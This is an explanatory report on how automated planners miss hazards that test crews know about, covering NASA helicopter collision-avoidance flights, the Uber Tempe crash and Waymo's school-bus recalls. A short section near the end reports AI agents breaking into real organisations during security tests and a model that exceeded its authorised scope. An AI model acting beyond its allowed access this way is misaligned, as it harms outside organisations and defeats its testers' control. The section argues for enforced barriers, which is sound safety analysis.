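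Stopping the run earlier helps far more. If the ownship's crew has read on the card to expect no right turn, and so rolls level five seconds into one, the aircraft has turned only 15 degrees and is still almost half a mile from its neighbour. It would take another 32 seconds to come within a quarter of a mile, which is plenty of time to turn back.

### How quickly pilots respond

Four seconds is close to the limit of what a pilot can do, even with a clear instruction. The shortest commonly assumed delay in a pilot's response is for helicopter engine failures. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, notes that civil requirements assume the pilot waits one second or the normal pilot reaction time, whichever is longer, before correcting.

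Pilots take longer to respond to traffic alerts. In NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023), the study that preceded the ACAS-Xr flights, six pilots flew conflicts in a moving-base simulator. In cruise, they responded to resolution advisories in under five seconds and to the earlier detect-and-avoid alerts in three to eight. On approach, they again responded in under five seconds when given vertical resolution advisories, but took 20 to 30 seconds when given only traffic advisories, which suggest no manoeuvre.

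Pilots also need time to complete a response after they start it. From a hover, the pilots took 17 seconds on average to disengage the hover mode and accelerate to 25 knots. Without detect-and-avoid guidance, two-thirds of the hover runs broke the en-route separation standard.

Air traffic control has a closer equivalent to a radioed knock-it-off. When aircraft approach parallel runways and one strays toward the other, a controller orders the threatened aircraft to break away. Hollister (1998) describes simulator studies of this order with airliner crews. The crews took under 8 seconds on average, and under 17 at most, to start the turn after the controller began the call. They apparently had better awareness of the situation than standard training and phraseology alone would give. In the side-by-side turn, the aircraft are already past their closest point eight seconds after the quarter-mile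 call.

A test crew that has just reviewed the knock-it-off should react faster than an airliner crew on a routine approach. In a small study reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. But even if Hollister's average time were halved, about four seconds would pass before the neighbour began to move, which is all the time available.

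### Whether they see the other aircraft

The rule on visual contact depends on pilots finding the other helicopter, and pilots who don't know where to look often fail. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, measured this in flight. Pilots from a university flying school flew a set route in a light aeroplane while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The researchers didn't tell them that the real purpose was to see whether they would spot another aircraft placed in their way.

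| Other aircraft | Times seen | Average distance when seen |
|---|---|---|
| Light aeroplane, overtaken | 55 of 60 | 1.35 NM |
| Helicopter, overtaken | 15 of 33 | 0.77 NM |
| Helicopter, head-on | 6 of 24 | 0.45 NM |
| Helicopter, crossing from the left | 8 of 11 | 0.73 NM |
| Helicopter, crossing from the right | 4 of 11 | 1.02 NM |
| Drone with an 18-foot wingspan, overtaken | 22 of 50 | 0.34 NM |

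The pilots failed to see 46 of the 79 helicopters, and 28 of those passed within 500 feet horizontally. When the pilots saw a head-on helicopter, it was usually much closer than three-quarters of a mile, the distance at which NASA would have ended the run.

NASA's crews had no such trouble, and each usually saw the other helicopter at between 1.5 and 7 miles. They were more experienced than ASSURE's pilots and were looking for larger helicopters than the Bell 206 in ASSURE's flights, but they also got the other aircraft's position from a tablet and a ground station. The visual rule worked partly because the rest of the procedure supported it.

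ASSURE's figures warrant some caution because most of the pilots were students, the samples for crossing helicopters are tiny, and the report carries a notice that the Federal Aviation Administration has yet to review it. Wearing the glasses may also have improved the results, since 41 of the 78 pilots surveyed said they had paid more attention to traffic than usual.

The side-by-side turn is especially hard on the neighbour's crew. When the aircraft are a quarter of a mile apart, the neighbour is almost straight ahead of the ownship, about 8 degrees right of the nose, but the ownship is behind the neighbour's left wing. In ASSURE's visibility model, a pilot in the left seat can see up to 120 degrees left of the nose, so the ownship drops out of view about a second after the quarter-mile limit. Under NASA's procedure, the neighbour's crew has to turn and change height while losing sight of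 the aircraft it has to avoid. The rule that the crew with the better view takes charge is therefore essential.

Seeing an aircraft does not guarantee avoiding it. In NASA's simulator, two approaches without resolution advisories ended in near mid-air collisions after the pilots waited to see the intruder before manoeuvring. ASSURE's simulations allowed 12 seconds between detection and manoeuvre in the standard case.

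### Five ways to close the gap

A team can avoid depending on those last few seconds by changing how it flies the test or what the software has to work with. The options don't all cover the same gaps:

| Remedy | Aircraft missing from the data | Distance set too small | Rule about direction or sequence | Late data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude separation | Yes | Yes | No, but the turn does no harm | Yes |
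| Banned turn directions | Yes, while the neighbour stays on that side | Only for turns | Direction only | Yes, while the neighbour stays on that side |
| Virtual restricted airspace | Yes, while the neighbour stays inside it | Yes | Partly | Yes, while the neighbour stays inside it |
| Adding the neighbour to the traffic list | Yes | Only with a larger distance | No | No |
| Run-time monitor | Only with its own source of data | Yes | Yes, if somebody writes the rule | Only with enough extra margin |

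Altitude separation is the most robust of these because it doesn't depend on the planner. ASSURE relied on it throughout. Its test aircraft flew 500 feet apart in height, and the safety pilots were told to step in if either strayed by 150 feet, so even if both strayed that far towards each other at once, 200 feet would have remained. In one encounter, the aeroplane flew directly over the helicopter. This separation let the researchers safely have students fly past aircraft they had never seen.

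Separating the aircraft by 500 feet of height can remove the conflict a team wants to test. AOP looked for conflicts within 450 feet vertically, so it would have had nothing to resolve. The planner also has to keep its aircraft at one height, which rules out climbs and descents. Both aircraft must measure height the same way, as NASA ensured by defining every encounter in GPS-based altitude.

Banning turns toward the neighbour matches the test procedure most closely. Sometimes the team can do this without changing the software, by placing the waypoints so that every turn leads away from the neighbour. Otherwise, the planner must take a longer route. In the side-by-side example, it could replace the 90-degree right turn with a 270-degree left turn, which would add roughly 100 seconds but bring the aircraft round about three miles from the neighbour. Someone has to remember to change the ban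 whenever the aircraft swap sides. The ban also doesn't prevent two straight courses from converging, and it can block a turn that would be the best escape.

Engineers could also draw virtual restricted airspace around the neighbour, as NASA's team did around the ownship to create AOP's corridors. But at 100 knots, the neighbour crosses a circle half a mile wide in 18 seconds, so a fixed zone would have to cover its whole planned track. For a ten-minute leg, that is a strip nearly 17 miles long, in a test area that measured 24 miles by 10. The planner could not cross the strip anywhere, even miles behind the neighbour, and AOP already performed less well when the team confined it. The ownship could also still make small turns toward the neighbour, as long as it turned back before the edge of the strip.

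Adding the neighbour to the traffic list lets the planner use all the airspace the neighbour isn't using. This is the right long-term fix for a planner that will always fly near other aircraft, but it makes the planner depend on the neighbour's data. Baccheschi and colleagues warn that software should not treat an aircraft as being at zero feet when its altitude report drops out. A planner that did so would fly into the path of a neighbour on its list because it would place that neighbour thousands of feet below. The team must also choose a separation distance that suits the run.

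A run-time monitor can react faster than any crew and can enforce a turning rule before the aircraft banks, but it also takes the most work. NASA's team was still far from having one, even with the architecture in place. Its engineers built their middleware on the ASTM practice for run-time assurance, and the middleware hosted both AOP and ACAS-Xr, so in principle ACAS-Xr could have monitored AOP's routes and intervened. But the team ran only one algorithm at a time, as a build-up to future research, and relied on the layers of people and displays to keep the helicopters separated.

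On a leg with a chase aircraft, where no conflict is intended, altitude separation and a line about turns on the test card will usually be enough. When the run is meant to create a conflict, the aircraft have to fly at or near the same altitude, and the software remedies become worthwhile.

### The case for relying on people, and against it

Procedures have the advantage of being quick to change. NASA's project treated even route files as configuration files and held them to the same strict controls as flight software. Baccheschi and colleagues complain that pilots and drone operators don't normally change their plans this way. A team under such controls might need days to add an aircraft to a settings file, but it can add a sentence to the briefing the same morning.

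A briefed rule is also easy to inspect, because the chase pilot, the test conductor and the safety pilot all read the same card and any of them can object. The rule doesn't depend on why the software turned the aircraft, so it covers a bug, a stale position report and a missing list entry equally well, while a software fix for one of these may do nothing about the others.

It does depend on attention, and a test flight uses up a lot of that. NASA's research pilots rated their workload as low to moderate, which still left them less capacity for other tasks. They rated the display for setting up encounters poorly for situational awareness and wanted a cue when the health of the data changed. They found the tablet hard to read in sunlight, and a flight-suit sleeve could press its buttons by accident. One pilot said the crew could feel uninformed when the people in the ground station went silent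 to work on a problem. None of this caused an accident, but someone has to notice a gentle turn within a few seconds under these conditions.

Procedures also limit what a test can reveal. The disputed ACAS-Xr run was called off before anyone could learn whether the software would have resumed its descent. This will happen again wherever a test limit is close to the software's own. AOP and two of the ACAS-Xr classes protected 1,500 feet, almost exactly the quarter of a mile at which the crews had to stop. Crews would therefore have to end a run just as the software was about to lose its own margin, when the run was most informative. Loosening the limit would not be worth the risk with people on board.

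The gap in the planner is most serious if it remains when the system goes into service. The rules worked with two crews who had briefed together, knew which manoeuvre to expect and had agreed who would level off and who would turn. A pilot who meets the same planner in ordinary traffic will have no such briefing or agreement and won't know which manoeuvre to expect. That pilot may not be listening on the same frequency, and will spot traffic about as well as ASSURE's students did. If a team has covered a gap with a procedure, whoever takes over the software needs to know about the gap as well as the successful flights.

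## The same gap in road vehicles and software agents

Self-driving cars operate among people who have not been briefed or seen a test card. In NASA's helicopter flights, the planner did not turn toward any aircraft it had not been set to avoid, so official investigations of cars can help check whether such gaps occur outside a constructed example.

### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with driving software by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The software was driving at about 45 mph, the speed limit, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision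 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along that lane and nowhere, alternately |
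| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors first detected her about 350 feet away, so the main failure was in predicting where she would go. The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a goal that depended on its type. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded that object's movement history. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. The woman was crossing the road throughout, but the software kept reclassifying her and predicting her path without her earlier positions.

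The software assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The factual section of the NTSB report attributes this failure to her being away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking. The report's analysis adds that any such system has difficulty identifying objects. If that difficulty mattered much, the software might have misclassified her even with a rule for jaywalkers.

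In the notation used earlier for planners, the woman was on the list $L$, so her case is not quite the same as that of an aircraft missing from the list. The error was in her predicted position $q_i(t)$. The software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane, so it found no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

As in the flight-test problem, the testers knew about a hazard that was missing from the software's goals. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly so that they would watch for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. The company relied on the operator to compensate for this omission.

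### Braking that waited for a person

Once the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The pause also gave the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when it began. After the pause, the software still could not prevent the collision within its braking limits. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

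The pause seems to have made only a modest difference, and an earlier prediction would have helped far more. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but it had only 1.2. Even if it had started braking at once, the car would still have hit her at between 32 and 35 mph under those limits.

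Uber's later changes support this. The company removed the pause, allowed much faster braking, kept an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified it, and added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber was testing its own fix on a case it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

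The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Volvo's braking would have worked as an independent monitor of the kind used in run-time assurance, with its own sensors and its own way of recognising a pedestrian.

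### The operator as the last safeguard

Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Camera footage shows her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start a response that prevented the crash.

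The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. This ordering makes sense if the operator was the main protection in an emergency, as Uber intended. But the report reviews research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. A long run of uneventful trips was likely to make her less attentive.

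Uber had also removed some of the support around her. Its cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events, but about five months before the crash the company gave both jobs to one person. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the camera facing her. NASA's pilots had a second crew and a ground station to back them up. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

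### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, operates driverless cars. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped bus, according to Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

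The cars did have a rule to stop for school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator in December, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", which included school buses. If the software calculated that a waiting car might be in the bus's way, it could prioritize moving over staying stopped.

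Those features were already in the software but had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. It then sometimes concluded that the car was obstructing a bus that had stopped for children. The rules to stop for buses and to make way for them were each reasonable, so engineers could have found the fault only by testing the two together with the new predictions.

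The Waymo defect therefore resembles the conflicting constraints described earlier for barrier filters and AOP's corridors more than a missing constraint. Waymo had to give the stopping rule priority over the obstruction rule, because adding "stop for school buses" would not have fixed the defect. It updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and later filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall report lists 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

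### Violations after the software change

School officials counted more incidents than Waymo's 12 citations. Before the recall, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. She asked whether the company had stopped driving while children travelled to and from school, as the district had requested. By late January 2026 the Austin count had reached 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The district reported that the violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine incidents since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the fault in the recall report can't explain them.

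One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an encounter in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

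A change to the software's priorities would not prevent that mistake. In Tempe the human safeguard failed to act, while in Austin a person acted wrongly and the car gave up a correct stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so other factors may emerge. According to the same report, six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, and five were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's chief safety officer has said he is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Five drivers breaking the law at one bus stop is consistent with his claim but can't establish it.

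In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to decide whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Opening a query doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned article whose writers say they read the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. If that total includes all 12 citations in the recall report, at least 13 incidents must have followed the fix.

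Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If the statement is complete, it is encouraging, but violations don't always lead to citations. The first known event in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

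Waymo has contained other gaps by restricting where and when its cars may drive. When the company found in 2026 that cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service while engineers worked on a permanent repair, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to a separate NHTSA recall notice. These restrictions serve the same purpose as altitude separation in a flight test. The Austin district asked for a similar restriction during school travel times and was still asking in January.

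### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some of their agents, programs that use a language model to carry out computer tasks, had acted on real organisations during security tests. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. The comparison with aircraft holds where testers assumed a boundary that nothing effectively enforced, like the briefed rule that nobody gave the planner, but not where an agent was told the boundary and crossed it anyway. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had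 shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike a planner with a hard constraint, an agent can be told a limit and still exceed it. Adding the missing rule is therefore a weaker remedy for agents than for planners, and testers need barriers that work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### Which cases investigators see

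An investigation can explain a single event in detail. The NTSB could identify, to the tenth of a second, when Uber's software reclassified the woman, and Waymo could trace its fault to one software release. None of the flight-test summaries discussed earlier gives outsiders that much detail about a missing rule. Investigators can also examine what would have happened with a different design, as Volvo did in its simulation.

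But investigations provide very little evidence of how often such failures happen. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the software driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The list doesn't include the times an operator braked for a jaywalker and nothing happened, although those would show how often the software needed help.

The Waymo cases have the same problem, even though there are more of them. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States. Dividing the 32 incidents in Austin and Atlanta by a national figure could understate the violation rate, because it would count encounters everywhere but violations in only two school districts. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations there. In a district without such cameras, a car could pass a stopped bus without anyone outside the company finding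 out.

Reporting rules also affect which failures come to light. According to NHTSA, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and five days later filed the report required by a standing order on crashes involving automated vehicles. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't produce a crash to report, and NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with the news coverage. Regulators can request more once they know what to look for. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it would seek to identify similar incidents.

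If the safety pilot stops a turn toward a chase aircraft in time, the turn also causes no damage. Outsiders may never learn about it unless the test team publishes it.
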